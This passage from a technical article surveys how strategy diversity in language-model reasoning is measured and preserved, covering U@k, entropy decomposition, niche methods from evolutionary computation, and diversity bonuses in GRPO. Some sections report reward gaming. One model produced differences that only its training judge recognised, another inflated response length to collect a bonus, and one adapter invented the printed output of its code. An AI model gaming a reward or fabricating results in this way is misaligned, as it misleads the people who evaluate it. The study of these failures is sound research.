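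They then had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by strategy and checked how often each measure gave the higher score to the set with more strategies. The measures that take little compute could usually distinguish sets with one strategy from sets with two. They were much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four, and so were measures designed for mathematics, such as the share of distinct equations.

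Strategy also seems to be the level of difference that matters for test-time search. Lee and colleagues built sets of answers that had the same size and average quality but covered different numbers of strategies. For three small models, sets with more strategies gave better results under majority voting, selection by a scoring model and pass@k. Additional strategies help only if the model can carry them out.

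### Counting strategies that work

Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026), in *ELITEREPLAY*, use two measures that count only correct answers. U@k is the expected number of distinct correct strategies among $k$ samples. If $n$ samples include $c_s$ correct ones that use strategy $s$, then

$$U@k = \sum_s \left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Each term is the chance that strategy $s$ appears at least once among $k$ samples picked at random from the $n$. It is the pass@k formula applied to that strategy.

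Effective diversity is the expected dissimilarity of two samples, where a pair scores zero unless both are correct. With $r_i = 1$ for a correct sample and 0 for a wrong one,

$$ED = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} r_i r_j \big(1 - \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j)\big)$$

where similarity runs from 0 to 1. Moussa and colleagues take this measure from *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which runs generated code to judge quality and diversity together.

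Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, and four are wrong. Of the six correct answers, three use strategy A, two use B and one uses C. If $k = 5$ of the ten answers are drawn at random, the draw includes a correct answer using A with probability $1 - 21/252 = 0.92$, B with probability $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$ and C with probability $1 - 126/252 = 0.50$. U@5 is the sum of these probabilities, 2.19. To compute effective diversity, let similarity be 1 within a strategy and 0 between strategies. Of the 45 pairs of answers, $3\cdot2 + 3\cdot1 + 2\cdot1 = 11$ contain two correct answers with different strategies, so effective diversity is $11/45 = 0.24$.

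| Ten samples | pass@1 | pass@5 | U@5 | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: A 3, B 2, C 1, wrong 4 | 60% | 100% | 2.19 | 0.24 |
| Model 2: A 6, wrong 4 | 60% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Model 3: A 5, B 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.99 | 0.56 |

Models 1 and 2 have the same pass@k for every $k$, but Model 2 has only one way of solving the problem. Real models can differ like this too. On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, Moussa and colleagues found that one trained model had a pass@128 of 74.8% and averaged 9.1 correct strategies per question, while another had a pass@128 of 73.7% and averaged 6.2.

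The two measures can rank models differently. Model 3 has fewer strategies than Model 1 but more than twice the effective diversity, because all of its answers are correct. U@k also rises with accuracy, though less directly. Lee and colleagues separate breadth from accuracy by counting the strategies among a fixed number of correct answers, usually 16.

### What entropy measures

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split entropy according to where the uncertainty lies. Let $Y$ be a complete answer, $R$ its reward and $p$ the probability that it is correct. Then

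$$H(Y) = H(R) + p\,H(Y \mid R=1) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid R=0)$$

Entropy splits into three terms, which are uncertainty about whether an answer is correct, variety among correct answers and variety among wrong ones. Among correct answers with sound reasoning, entropy splits again into variety of strategies and variety of wording within each strategy.

Suppose a model is right half the time. Its correct answers are spread evenly over two strategies with two wordings each (2 bits), and its wrong answers are spread evenly over eight possibilities (3 bits). Total entropy is $1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 + 0.5 \cdot 3 = 3.5$ bits. Training could make the model always right while keeping both strategies and both wordings of each. It could also make the model always right with only one strategy, in four equally likely wordings. Entropy falls from 3.5 to 2 bits in both cases, but in the second the model has lost a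 strategy.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five variants of it. Two of the variants, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, come from Cui and colleagues and limit updates on high-covariance tokens. "Strategies kept" in the table below compares each trained model's effective number of strategies with the base model's. The effective number is $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy across strategies, so two equally common strategies count as 2 and a 90/10 split counts as 1.38.

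| Method | 3B: average accuracy / pass@64 / strategies kept | 7B: average accuracy / pass@64 / strategies kept |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.1 / 92.8 / 100 | 19.5 / 94.8 / 100 |
| GRPO | 24.4 / 93.0 / 94.2 | 31.7 / 93.0 / 89.6 |
| DAPO | 24.4 / 91.2 / 91.1 | 33.4 / 92.6 / 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 27.8 / 93.2 / 96.0 | 28.6 / – / 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 23.4 / 93.6 / 94.8 | 35.7 / 94.0 / 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 22.8 / 93.2 / 99.9 | 31.0 / 94.8 / 96.2 |
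| GTPO | 24.0 / 85.6 / 83.7 | 31.4 / 89.6 / 85.9 |

(The 7B Clip-Cov run broke down late in training, so its figures come from an earlier checkpoint.)

Higher entropy did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Among the 3B models, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet its 3B model reached 61.0% on MATH500, against 48.6% for the base model. Part of the explanation is that much of the entropy is in wrong answers, which had higher entropy per token than correct ones for all 12 models compared. When Yu and colleagues restricted the comparison to questions with enough of both correct and wrong answers, the gap was statistically clear for 10 of the 12.

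The rankings in the table are uncertain because the study used one random seed and one model family, and a single AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The GTPO result is more reliable because the gain is large. But GTPO also kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes, so near-total entropy collapse may still be a useful warning sign. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, although this pattern is based on only five or six models per size. Yu and colleagues did not measure variety of wording within strategies, so that part of their scheme is untested.

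Jin and colleagues found that the link between entropy and performance depends on the task. During mathematics training, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on a coding benchmark and +0.63 on instruction following. Entropy tracked how varied the responses were, but not whether that variety was useful.

This is also why raising the temperature is a poor substitute for new strategies. If added noise has a 1% chance of moving a model off its usual path at each token, fewer than 1% of 500-token solutions stay on that path, but nothing makes the departures add up to another method. In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue that smaller models provide more coherent variety. They infer this from pass@k results in which a 4B model overtook an 8B model on competition problems from $k = 32$ onwards,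 but pass@k doesn't count distinct strategies.

### Who chooses the descriptor

Evolutionary algorithms that compare behaviour usually reduce it to a behaviour descriptor, a short list of features such as where a robot ends up. The choice of features matters. When *Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) replaced the descriptors with random numbers, its search method did no better than a plain genetic algorithm.

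Traditionally, the experimenter picks the features used to compare solutions. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) found that hand-made descriptors usually contain only a few traits, often spatial ones, and often describe only the final state. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) notes that hand-made descriptors require expertise and can miss important relationships. *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances* proposes using several measures, either averaged or in rotation, so that the result doesn't depend on one choice.

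Algorithms can also learn descriptors. AURORA trains a network to compress the robots' sensor recordings into a few numbers, which it uses as the descriptor. This removes the need to name the features in advance, but people can't be sure what the learned features mean. A learned descriptor should at least have similar values when the same controller runs twice. *AutoQD* (2025) checks this for its own method and for AURORA.

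Programs can be compared with less effort because their structure is explicit. Moussa and colleagues parse each database query and record features such as joins, subqueries and aggregation, so the same query always gets the same description. But a join and a subquery can express the same idea, so some of the 9.1 "strategies" may differ more in syntax than in approach.

A language model can label strategies when structure is not enough to tell them apart. In the same study, a model read up to 1,000 verified queries, defined 24 approaches and assigned one to each new query. These labels and structural features together guided the search, and the results were evaluated with a separate measure that did not use the model. Separate evaluation is good practice, but the two measures are not fully independent because they share features such as joins and subqueries.

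*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) searches for varied recommendations without using fixed categories. It finds the three stored items whose embeddings are most similar to a new item's, then asks a language model whether the new item is novel. Comparing only three items takes little compute, but if a paraphrase's embedding is far from the original's, the model isn't given the original to compare.

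### Unreliable labels

People also disagree about whether two solutions use the same strategy. Lee and colleagues' annotators agreed on 80% of pairs, with 91% agreement in algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. Half the pairs were meant to share a strategy and half to differ, so coin flips would agree about 50% of the time. GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of pairs, and it disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators agreed with each other.

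Yang and colleagues prepared more and got higher agreement. They first sorted human solutions to 80 problems into 217 strategies, and their human coders agreed 93% of the time. Two language models then matched 924 model-written solutions to these strategies and agreed on 85% of them. Four frontier models from early 2026 each solved at least 95% of the problems when asked for one solution, but when asked for several, each produced only 110 to 184 valid strategies by this count. The comparison is harsh on the models because it compares one response from a model with solutions collected from a whole community.

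Labelling errors directly affect U@k. If a labeller mistakes Model 1's three uses of strategy A for three different strategies, U@5 rises from 2.19 to 2.78 although the model hasn't changed. In early trials, Lee and colleagues' judge often split strategies this way, so they prompted it to merge doubtful cases. The count therefore depends partly on the prompt, and comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute numbers.

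### Rewarding the measure

A diversity measure that works for evaluation can fail as a reward. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) describes DIVER, a method that adds a bonus for answers that share little text, or few equations, with the others in the group. DIVER caps the bonus and gives it only to correct answers, which stops the model from trading correctness for variety but not from rewording one strategy.

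Lee and colleagues found that this largely happened. In a 7B model, 16 correct answers contained an average of 1.96 strategies before training, 1.76 after GRPO, and 1.52 and 1.57 after the two versions of DIVER. About 81% of the gain in textual diversity came from pairs of answers that used the same strategy. In a 3B model, training with the equation bonus resulted in 1.88 strategies, slightly more than GRPO's 1.79 but fewer than the base model's 2.30.

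Rewarding strategies directly gave worse results. Lee and colleagues had a 35B open model group the correct answers during training and gave a larger bonus to answers in smaller groups. GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training, counted 1.43 to 1.50 strategies for the final 3B model, fewer than with GRPO. With one version of the bonus, the training judge's count fell by 18% and GPT-5.2's by 38%. The model had apparently learned to produce differences that only the training judge recognised. Even by the training judge's counts, the reward barely worked, since the final counts were close to the one for GRPO. This result comes from one small model, but it shows why the evaluation needs a different judge from the reward.

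Even with a perfect measure of diversity, the way a bonus is combined with the reward can cause problems. Suppose each answer's reward is multiplied by the share of other answers that differ from it. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores 0, while one that is right 30% of the time and never repeats itself scores 0.3. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this distortion and notes that bonuses added to the reward, instead of multiplied, are very sensitive to their scale.

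### Hard cases

Two proofs that differ only in their variable names should count as one solution, but a change of notation can also change the strategy. Putting a geometry problem into coordinates, for example, lets the solver replace constructions with algebra. A reasonable test is whether the change makes new steps possible, though some cases remain arguable. On the cube problem, GPT-5.4 started from all 6,561 colourings of an eight-cube tower and subtracted those with too many cubes of one colour. This counts as splitting by the leftover colour in Yang and colleagues' scheme, but another coder could fairly call it a third strategy.

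Different reasoning can lead to the same program. One chain of thought might derive a recurrence while another spots a pattern in small cases, and both might end in the same loop. A store of programs needs only one copy of that loop, but training should treat the two chains of thought as different. The update reinforces the reasoning along with the program, and spotting patterns will fail on some problems where deriving the recurrence works.

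The hardest case is a written strategy that did not produce the answer. Yang and colleagues code whether a strategy is valid separately from whether its result is correct, and Yu and colleagues count strategies only in answers whose reasoning a model judges sound. These checks catch faulty derivations but not a sound derivation that a model wrote after recalling the answer, which is a real possibility for competition problems with published solutions. Changing a step and letting the model continue would give some evidence of whether the answer depends on that step, because if it does, the answer should change. Without such a test, a model that remembers 1260 and then writes out both cube arguments gets credit for two strategies, even if it could use neither on a new problem.

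## Niches: sharing, crowding and clearing

Niche methods confine most of the competition to similar candidates, which makes it harder for copies of one good solution to push out a different one that is just as good. The methods differ in how they judge similarity and in what happens to the candidates that lose.

Theorists compare these methods on TwoMax, a function of $n$ bits with two equal peaks:

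$$\text{TwoMax}(x) = \max\{\text{number of 1s in } x,\ \text{number of 0s in } x\}$$

With 30 bits, a string with 27 ones and a string with 27 zeros both score 27, and the two peaks are all ones and all zeros. A population can easily climb either peak, but keeping strings at both is hard because the peaks differ in every bit.

The base algorithm, which Sudholt analyses, creates one child per step, and that child competes with the worst member of the population. Here the population has $\mu$ strings, and mutation flips each bit with probability $1/n$. A niche method succeeds if adding it lets the algorithm find both peaks in about $\mu n \log n$ steps, roughly $\mu$ times as many as a single hill climber needs to find one.

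### Fitness sharing

Sharing divides a candidate's fitness by its niche count, which measures how crowded its surroundings are:

$$f'(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_{y}\mathrm{sh}(x,y)}, \qquad \mathrm{sh}(x,y)=\max\left\{0,\ 1-\left(\frac{d(x,y)}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}\right\}$$

The sum runs over the whole population, including $x$ itself. The distance between two candidates is $d$, and $\sigma$ is the sharing radius, beyond which candidates do not affect each other. The exponent $\alpha$, usually 1, sets how quickly the effect fades with distance. A candidate with no neighbours within the radius has a niche count of 1 and keeps its full fitness. If six candidates are identical and have no other neighbours, each keeps a sixth of its fitness.

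Suppose three 30-bit strings have 30, 29 and 3 ones, distance is the difference in the number of ones, and $\sigma = 15$. The first two are 1 apart, so each has a niche count of $1 + 14/15 = 1.93$. Dividing by this count lowers their fitness from 30 and 29 to 15.5 and 15.0. The third string has no neighbors within $\sigma$, so it keeps its fitness of 27 and now ranks first, despite having the lowest raw fitness.

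One radius for the whole search space works only if the peaks are spaced fairly evenly, and choosing it takes some idea of how many peaks there are. On TwoMax, theorists use $\sigma = n/2$, the smallest radius that separates the two sides, which they can do because they know there are two peaks. Wong (2015) points out in *Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* that the formula also ties fitness to distance, although the two should be independent. Adding 1,000 to every score, for example, doesn't change which solutions score higher, but it makes crowding matter far more than quality.

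### Crowding

In crowding, a child competes with one similar candidate for a place in the population. Wong traces the idea to a 1970 thesis by Cavicchio, in which a child replaced its parent if the child was fitter. In De Jong's 1975 version, the child is compared with a few randomly chosen members and competes with the most similar one.

In deterministic crowding, a child replaces its parent if it scores at least as well, and is discarded otherwise. With crossover there are two parents, and the child usually competes with the more similar one. Without crossover, the method needs no distance measure or radius, only the assumption that children resemble their parents. The population then amounts to $\mu$ separate hill climbers.

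On TwoMax, each climber is equally likely to reach either peak. The chance that all $\mu$ climbers reach the same one is $2 \times 2^{-\mu}$, so the population reaches both peaks with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\mu+1}$, which is 0.998 for ten climbers.

Deterministic crowding doesn't require the number of peaks to be specified, but it finds a rare peak no more often than independent restarts would. If only 5% of starting points lead to a peak, ten climbers all miss it 60% of the time, and it takes 59 climbers to find it with 95% probability.

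Probabilistic crowding softens the contest. A child $y$ replaces its parent $x$ with probability $f(y)/(f(x)+f(y))$, so that weaker niches have a chance of surviving.

Restricted tournament selection is closer to De Jong's scheme. It draws $w$ random members, finds the one nearest to the child, and keeps the fitter of the two. A child that lands in a different niche from its parent then competes within its new niche, but only if the draw includes a member of that niche. With $w = 2$ and a population split evenly between two peaks, a quarter of the draws contain no member of the child's niche.

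### Clearing

Clearing lets only the best members of each niche keep their fitness. The algorithm sorts the population by fitness and starts with the best candidate. Within the clearing radius $\sigma$ of that candidate, the fittest $\kappa$ candidates, including the best one, keep their fitness, and the rest have theirs set to zero. The algorithm then repeats this step from the next-best candidate whose fitness is not zero.

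With $\sigma = 15$ and $\kappa = 1$, clearing five 30-bit strings with 30, 29, 20, 6 and 3 ones leaves two with their fitness intact, one mostly ones and the other mostly zeros. The string of all ones wins its niche and clears the strings with 29 and 20 ones. The best remaining string, with 3 ones, wins its own niche and clears the one with 6.

The cleared strings stay in the population if there is room. Since they all have zero fitness, selection no longer favors one over another, and they wander at random. This lets them cross a fitness valley that would stop a hill climber.

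Clearing, like sharing, needs a niche radius. It also needs a population large enough to hold a winner from every niche plus some individuals that keep exploring. Speciation, a related family of methods, divides the population into species around their fittest members and carries those members unchanged into the next generation.

### Results on TwoMax

*Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2022) collects most of the proved results. In the table, "tends to 0" means tends to 0 as the strings get longer, and "certain" means the expected time to find both peaks is of order $\mu n \log n$.

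| Mechanism | Chance of finding both peaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Tends to 0 | $\mu$ grows more slowly than $n/\log n$ |
| No duplicate strings | Tends to 0 | $\mu$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$ |
| No two strings with equal fitness | Tends to 0 | $\mu$ at most polynomial in $n$ |
| Probabilistic crowding | Exponentially small | Any $\mu$ |
| Restricted tournament, small window | Tends to 0 | $\mu$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/w}$ |
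| Restricted tournament, large window | At least $1-2^{-\mu'+3}$, where $\mu'$ is the smaller of $\mu$ and $\log n$ | $w \ge 2.5\,\mu \ln n$ |
| Deterministic crowding | At least $1-2^{-\mu+1}$ | $\mu$ at most polynomial in $n$ |
| Fitness sharing, $\sigma = n/2$ | Certain | $\mu \ge 3$, one child per step, distance in number of ones |
| Clearing, $\sigma = n/2$ | Certain | $\mu \ge \kappa n^2/4$, at most polynomial in $n$ |
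| Clearing, $\sigma = 1$ | Certain | $\mu \ge (n+1)\kappa$, distance in number of ones |

Without a mechanism to preserve diversity, the first peak the search finds takes over the population. A mutation copies the string of all ones whenever it flips no bits, which happens more than a third of the time, and each copy can then be copied too. Strings nearer the other peak must keep improving to survive. Once they are gone, reaching that peak requires flipping all $n$ bits in a single mutation. For 30 bits, the odds against that are about $2 \times 10^{44}$ to 1.

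Banning duplicates barely helps, because the top string has $n$ distinct neighbours that differ from it in one bit. Each scores $n-1$, so they can fill a small population. The equivalent for a language model would be to reject answers that repeat an earlier one word for word but accept every paraphrase.

Banning equal fitness values fails because strings on opposite sides can have the same score, so a new string with 27 ones replaces an old string with 27 zeros. After one side reaches its peak, it easily produces slightly worse strings at every level below, and these replace the other side's strings level by level. A 0/1 reward likewise gives all correct answers the same score.

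Probabilistic crowding fails in the opposite way, keeping variety but losing quality. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation*, show that the contest between parent and child is almost a coin toss. If a parent scores 80 out of 100 and its child 81, the child wins 50.3% of the time. But at 80, a random one-bit change is four times as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so the population slides back towards 50. This happens at any population size, even if the search runs for exponential time.

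Raising a base $a$ to the power of the fitness makes the fitter candidate more likely to win the contest. Counting only one-bit changes, progress then stalls when the share of correct bits reaches $a/(1+a)$, which is two thirds for $a = 2$ and 99% for $a = 99$. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt prove that the base has to grow about as fast as $n$, at which point the method behaves like deterministic crowding. This problem arises when scores rise in small steps. With a 0/1 reward, a correct child always beats a wrong parent, and only ties are decided at random.

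Sharing has the least restrictive conditions, and it can work even when the whole population starts on one side. Strings near the top of that peak lower each other's shared fitness until strings further down outrank them, and the population spreads down the slope and over to the other peak.

But this depends on adding one child at a time. Sudholt reports that with two parents and two children per step, both survivors almost always end up at the same peak. With a larger batch, the population can even lose the peak. Suppose a pool contains six copies of the 30-bit optimum and two strings with 29 ones. The optimum's shared fitness is 3.814 and the other strings' is 3.816, so a population of two would keep the two inferior strings. Removing the worst string, recomputing shared fitness and repeating would keep two copies of the optimum instead. GRPO also scores a whole group at once.

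How well clearing works depends heavily on how distance is measured. If distance is the difference in the number of ones, clearing with a radius of 1 finds the best string for any function of the number of ones. If distance is the number of differing bits, the same radius makes every niche a single string, so clearing does no more than the ban on duplicates and fails. The wider radius works with either distance but needs a much larger population, 225 strings for $n = 30$ and $\kappa = 1$. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, suspect that a population proportional to $n$ would be enough. They also prove that a population much smaller than $n$ fails, because new descendants of the winner keep replacing the strings that are drifting away from it before any of them gets far enough.

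TwoMax is an unusually favorable test for sharing because the designer knows the right radius and distance measure. Wong tested several methods on the design of an optical grating, where nobody knows the peaks in advance. Each run had 10,000 evaluations and a population of 50. Differential evolution, an evolutionary method for real-valued problems, found an average of 42 distinct good designs per run with crowding and none with sharing. The sharing radius was 1,000, while designs counted as distinct if they were 0.1 apart, so a better radius might have helped. Still, needing the right radius is a disadvantage of sharing on problems where nobody knows it.

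### Sharing a reward in GRPO

In the earlier GRPO group of eight with seven correct answers, plain rewards give +0.38 to each correct answer and −2.65 to the wrong one. Suppose six of the correct answers use strategy A and one uses strategy B.

Sharing treats each strategy as a niche and divides each answer's reward by the number of answers in its niche. The A answers now get 1/6 each, B gets 1 and the wrong answer gets 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.289, so the advantage is +2.60 for B, −0.87 for the wrong answer and −0.29 for each of the six A answers, even though they are correct.

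This happens because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. With $m$ correct strategies in a group of $G$ answers, the shared rewards add up to $m$ and average $m/G$. If a strategy has more than $G/m$ answers (four here), each of those answers gets a below-average reward.

A genetic algorithm would handle the same shared rewards well, because fitness-proportional selection would give half the offspring to A, half to B and none to the wrong answer. The next table compares this with a single policy-gradient step of size 1 for a model that has one logit per answer and starts with probabilities of 75% for A, 12.5% for B and 12.5% for the wrong answer.

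| Method | Advantages (A / B / wrong) | Probabilities afterwards (A / B / wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional selection, shared rewards | – | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| GRPO, plain rewards | +0.38 / +0.38 / −2.65 | 81.8 / 10.8 / 7.4 |
| GRPO, shared rewards | −0.29 / +2.60 / −0.87 | 67.9 / 19.5 / 12.6 |
| GRPO, shared advantages | +0.22 / +1.32 / −2.65 | 78.9 / 13.1 / 8.0 |

Plain rewards raise accuracy to 92.6% but lower B's probability. Shared rewards raise B's probability by more than half, but they also make the wrong answer slightly more likely, even though its advantage is the lowest of the three. This happens because A is six times as common as the wrong answer, so A's small negative advantage lowers its logit twice as much in total, and part of the probability A loses goes to the wrong answer.

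The last row shows one remedy, which computes the advantages from plain rewards, adds up the positive ones, and splits the total equally among the correct strategies. It then divides each strategy's share equally among its answers. Every correct answer keeps a positive advantage, and the wrong one keeps its full penalty. Dividing by the number of answers cancels the effect of sampling a common strategy more often, so A and B gain equally in logit and the ratio of A to B stays at six. This version therefore stops the narrowing without reversing it, and its accuracy is 0.6 points lower than with plain rewards.

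Softer division, by the square root of the niche count, still leaves A's advantage at −0.09. Adding a rarity bonus to the plain reward works better in this group. If each correct answer receives a reward of $1 + \lambda/n$, where $n$ is the number of answers using its strategy, A's advantage stays positive when $\lambda$ is below 1.5.

But a bonus added to the reward has too much influence when all eight answers are correct. The plain rewards are then equal, so only the bonus varies, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies its differences. With seven A answers and one B, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65 however small $\lambda$ is. Training can avoid this by adding the bonus after the division, or by skipping groups that are all correct.

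Sharing has two weaknesses under any of these formulas. First, it heavily rewards labelling errors. If the labeller mistakes one of the six A answers for a new strategy, shared rewards give that answer +1.70 and the other five −0.48. A lucky guess or an exploit of the evaluator would get the same extra reward for being unusual. Second, sharing protects a rare strategy only in groups where sampling happens to produce it.

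### Bonuses for differing from the group

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, reward each answer for what it adds to the variety of its group. An embedding model gives the similarity of each pair of answers, from 0 to 1. With $m_i$ as answer $i$'s average similarity to the others, the diversity of a set $S$ is

$$D(S) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log(1+m_i)$$

An answer's score $s_i$ is the diversity of the whole group minus its diversity without that answer. Training then replaces the GRPO advantage $\hat{A}_i$ with $\hat{A}_i + \lambda s_i$. The bonus $\lambda s_i$ is added after the division by the standard deviation, so it isn't inflated when every answer in the group is correct.

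If the similarity measure recognised strategies perfectly, the scores in the group of eight would be −0.04 for each A answer and +0.12 for both B and the wrong answer. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantages become +0.34 for each A answer, +0.49 for B and −2.53 for the wrong answer. This is much gentler than sharing, but SetPO gives the wrong answer the same bonus as the rare correct one. In a group where every answer is wrong, only the bonus is left, and the update favours the most unusual mistakes. That might help a model search for a first correct answer, or it might only teach it to produce rambling answers.

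Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on grade-school problems, with six answers per question. SetPO raised average pass@1 on six benchmarks to 52.8%, from 47.2% with plain GRPO. Adding SetPO to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, gave a smaller gain, from 51.7% to 53.8%.

Their more telling test uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. With seven answers per question in training, a 3B model found at least two distinct correct expressions for 415 problems, compared with 351 under GRPO. It averaged 3.5 distinct expressions on those problems, compared with 2.3 under GRPO. Distinct expressions differ more substantially than rewordings do, though some may only reorder the same operations. On ordinary mathematics, the similarity score comes from embeddings, which Lee and colleagues found do not reliably distinguish a new strategy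 from a paraphrase.

DIVER gives its bonus only to correct answers, and an experiment in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* shows why. When the bonus went to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the model learned to increase its bonus by writing longer and longer responses, and its test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth but didn't restore accuracy.

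This seems to contradict the SetPO results, where wrong answers also earn a bonus. One likely reason is that DIVER adds the bonus to the reward before the division, so in a group with no correct answers, the bonus becomes the entire signal at full strength. Its measure of textual overlap may also be easier to game through length than an embedding.

The bonus can change which policy is best, although the DIVER paper includes a theorem that it can't. The proof treats the bonus as a series of changes in diversity from one token to the next, which cancel except at the end. The diversity of the finished answer remains, and it differs between answers, so the total reward does change. Giving the bonus only to correct answers is a better safeguard. If the bonus can add at most 10% to a correct answer's reward, a policy that is always right can lose only to one that is right at least 91% of the time.

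With two bonuses combined, DIVER averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a raised clipping limit. Its pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 50.0%, 6.7 points (two problems) ahead of the best alternative. These gains are hard to attribute to new strategies, because Lee and colleagues counted fewer strategies in a 7B model after DIVER training than after GRPO. The bonuses may help in another way, such as by maintaining a learning signal on questions the model already solves.

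### Policies that repel each other

Niches can also form among whole models, which persist from one update to the next. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in October, train a population of policies that push each other apart. Their method, RePPO, starts from an objective called Soft QD (for quality-diversity), which Hedayatian and Nikolaidis had introduced earlier. For $N$ policies with qualities $f_i$ and behaviour descriptors $b_i$, it is

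$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

The first sum rewards quality. The second subtracts a penalty for each pair of policies, which is largest when both are good and behave alike. The scale $\ell$ acts like the sharing radius, except that the penalty decreases smoothly as their behavior diverges and never reaches zero.

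The gradient of $S$ for policy $k$ has two parts. One moves its behaviour away from its neighbours. The other changes its quality, with weight

$$W_k = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \ne k}\sqrt{\frac{f_i}{f_k}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert b_k - b_i\rVert^2}{\ell^2}\right)$$

This weight can be negative. For four identical policies of quality 1, it is $1 - 3/2 = -0.5$. Their total is $4 - 6 = -2$, and doubling every policy's quality would lower it to −4. The repelling part can't separate them, because it vanishes when two policies behave exactly alike. So the objective pushes down the quality of a crowd of good policies, much as shared rewards give a negative advantage to strategy A.

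Hedayatian and colleagues tried the exact weight on a simulated humanoid robot, with 32 policies. In all three runs, the policies learned to fail, for example by falling over immediately, and never recovered. The best policy scored 282 on average, against 8,336 when the researchers fixed the weight at 1. RePPO therefore always uses a weight of 1 and also caps the repulsion.

With those changes, repulsion can find better solutions as well as different ones. In the Atari game Seaquest, independently trained policies all patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five RePPO runs, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained ones.

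For language models, Hedayatian and colleagues trained five adapters (small sets of trainable weights) on top of a shared frozen model, using competition problems and a right-or-wrong reward. Four descriptors measured how much of a correct solution was code, how often it checked itself, how much mathematical notation it used, and how much it relied on lists and headings. Wrong solutions counted as zero on all four, so a model couldn't stand out through wrong solutions in an unusual style. For comparison, they trained another five adapters the same way but without repulsion.

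| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@40 | Effective number of behaviours | Classifier identifies the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, independent | 42.3 | 71.3 | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RePPO | 41.3 | 71.5 | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, independent | 56.0 | 79.3 | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite-4.1-3B, RePPO | 55.0 | 79.1 | 2.57 | 81% |

(Pass@40 pools eight answers from each of the five members. A classifier guessing at random would identify the author 20% of the time.)

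The members became easy to tell apart, and pass@1 fell by one point. But together they solved no more problems than the independent group, because they differed mainly in presentation. When asked how many ways eight children can sit in a row with two of them side by side, all the Qwen3 members used the same argument. One member added Python code to nearly every solution and made up the output, which was what the code would actually have printed in only half the cases.

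On one triangle problem, four members used Heron's formula and one dropped a perpendicular, which hints that the members differ in strategy, but this is only one sample from each. The experiment shows that repulsion is compatible with training language models, but not yet that it preserves strategies. Showing that would require descriptors that measure strategy.

### Niches without training

At test time the model's weights aren't updated, so a niche method can't train the model to give good answers less often. It can only change which candidates go into a vote, a compute-intensive check or another round of rewriting.

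Clearing is useful when a person or a slow test can check only a few answers. The program takes the highest-ranked answer, sets aside the others that use its strategy, and moves on to the best of the rest. Suppose three checks are possible, and strategies A, B and C work with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, independently of each other. If all A answers succeed or fail together, checking three of them finds a solution 50% of the time, while checking one answer from each strategy finds one 72% of the time. If the A answers fail independently, for instance because of arithmetic slips, at least one of three is correct 87.5% of the time, and clearing lowers the success rate. The case for niches therefore depends on whether answers that share a strategy tend to fail together.

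Voting involves the same trade-off. Say ten of sixteen answers use a flawed strategy and agree on 42, while the other six, split evenly between two other strategies, agree on 56. An ordinary vote picks 42, but giving each strategy one vote picks 56. If the common strategy is sound and the two rare ones share a misconception, giving each strategy one vote picks the wrong answer.

The Soft QD objective is harmless when used to pick a subset of answers. A second copy of an answer adds nothing to the total and a third lowers it, so selection leaves the third out, whereas in training the same drop pushes a good policy to get worse. SetPO's score can also rank answers for removal, since Li and colleagues prove that it falls whenever an answer becomes more similar to another. But it ignores quality, and in the group of eight it rates the wrong answer as highly as B, so a program would first need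 to discard answers that fail the evaluator.

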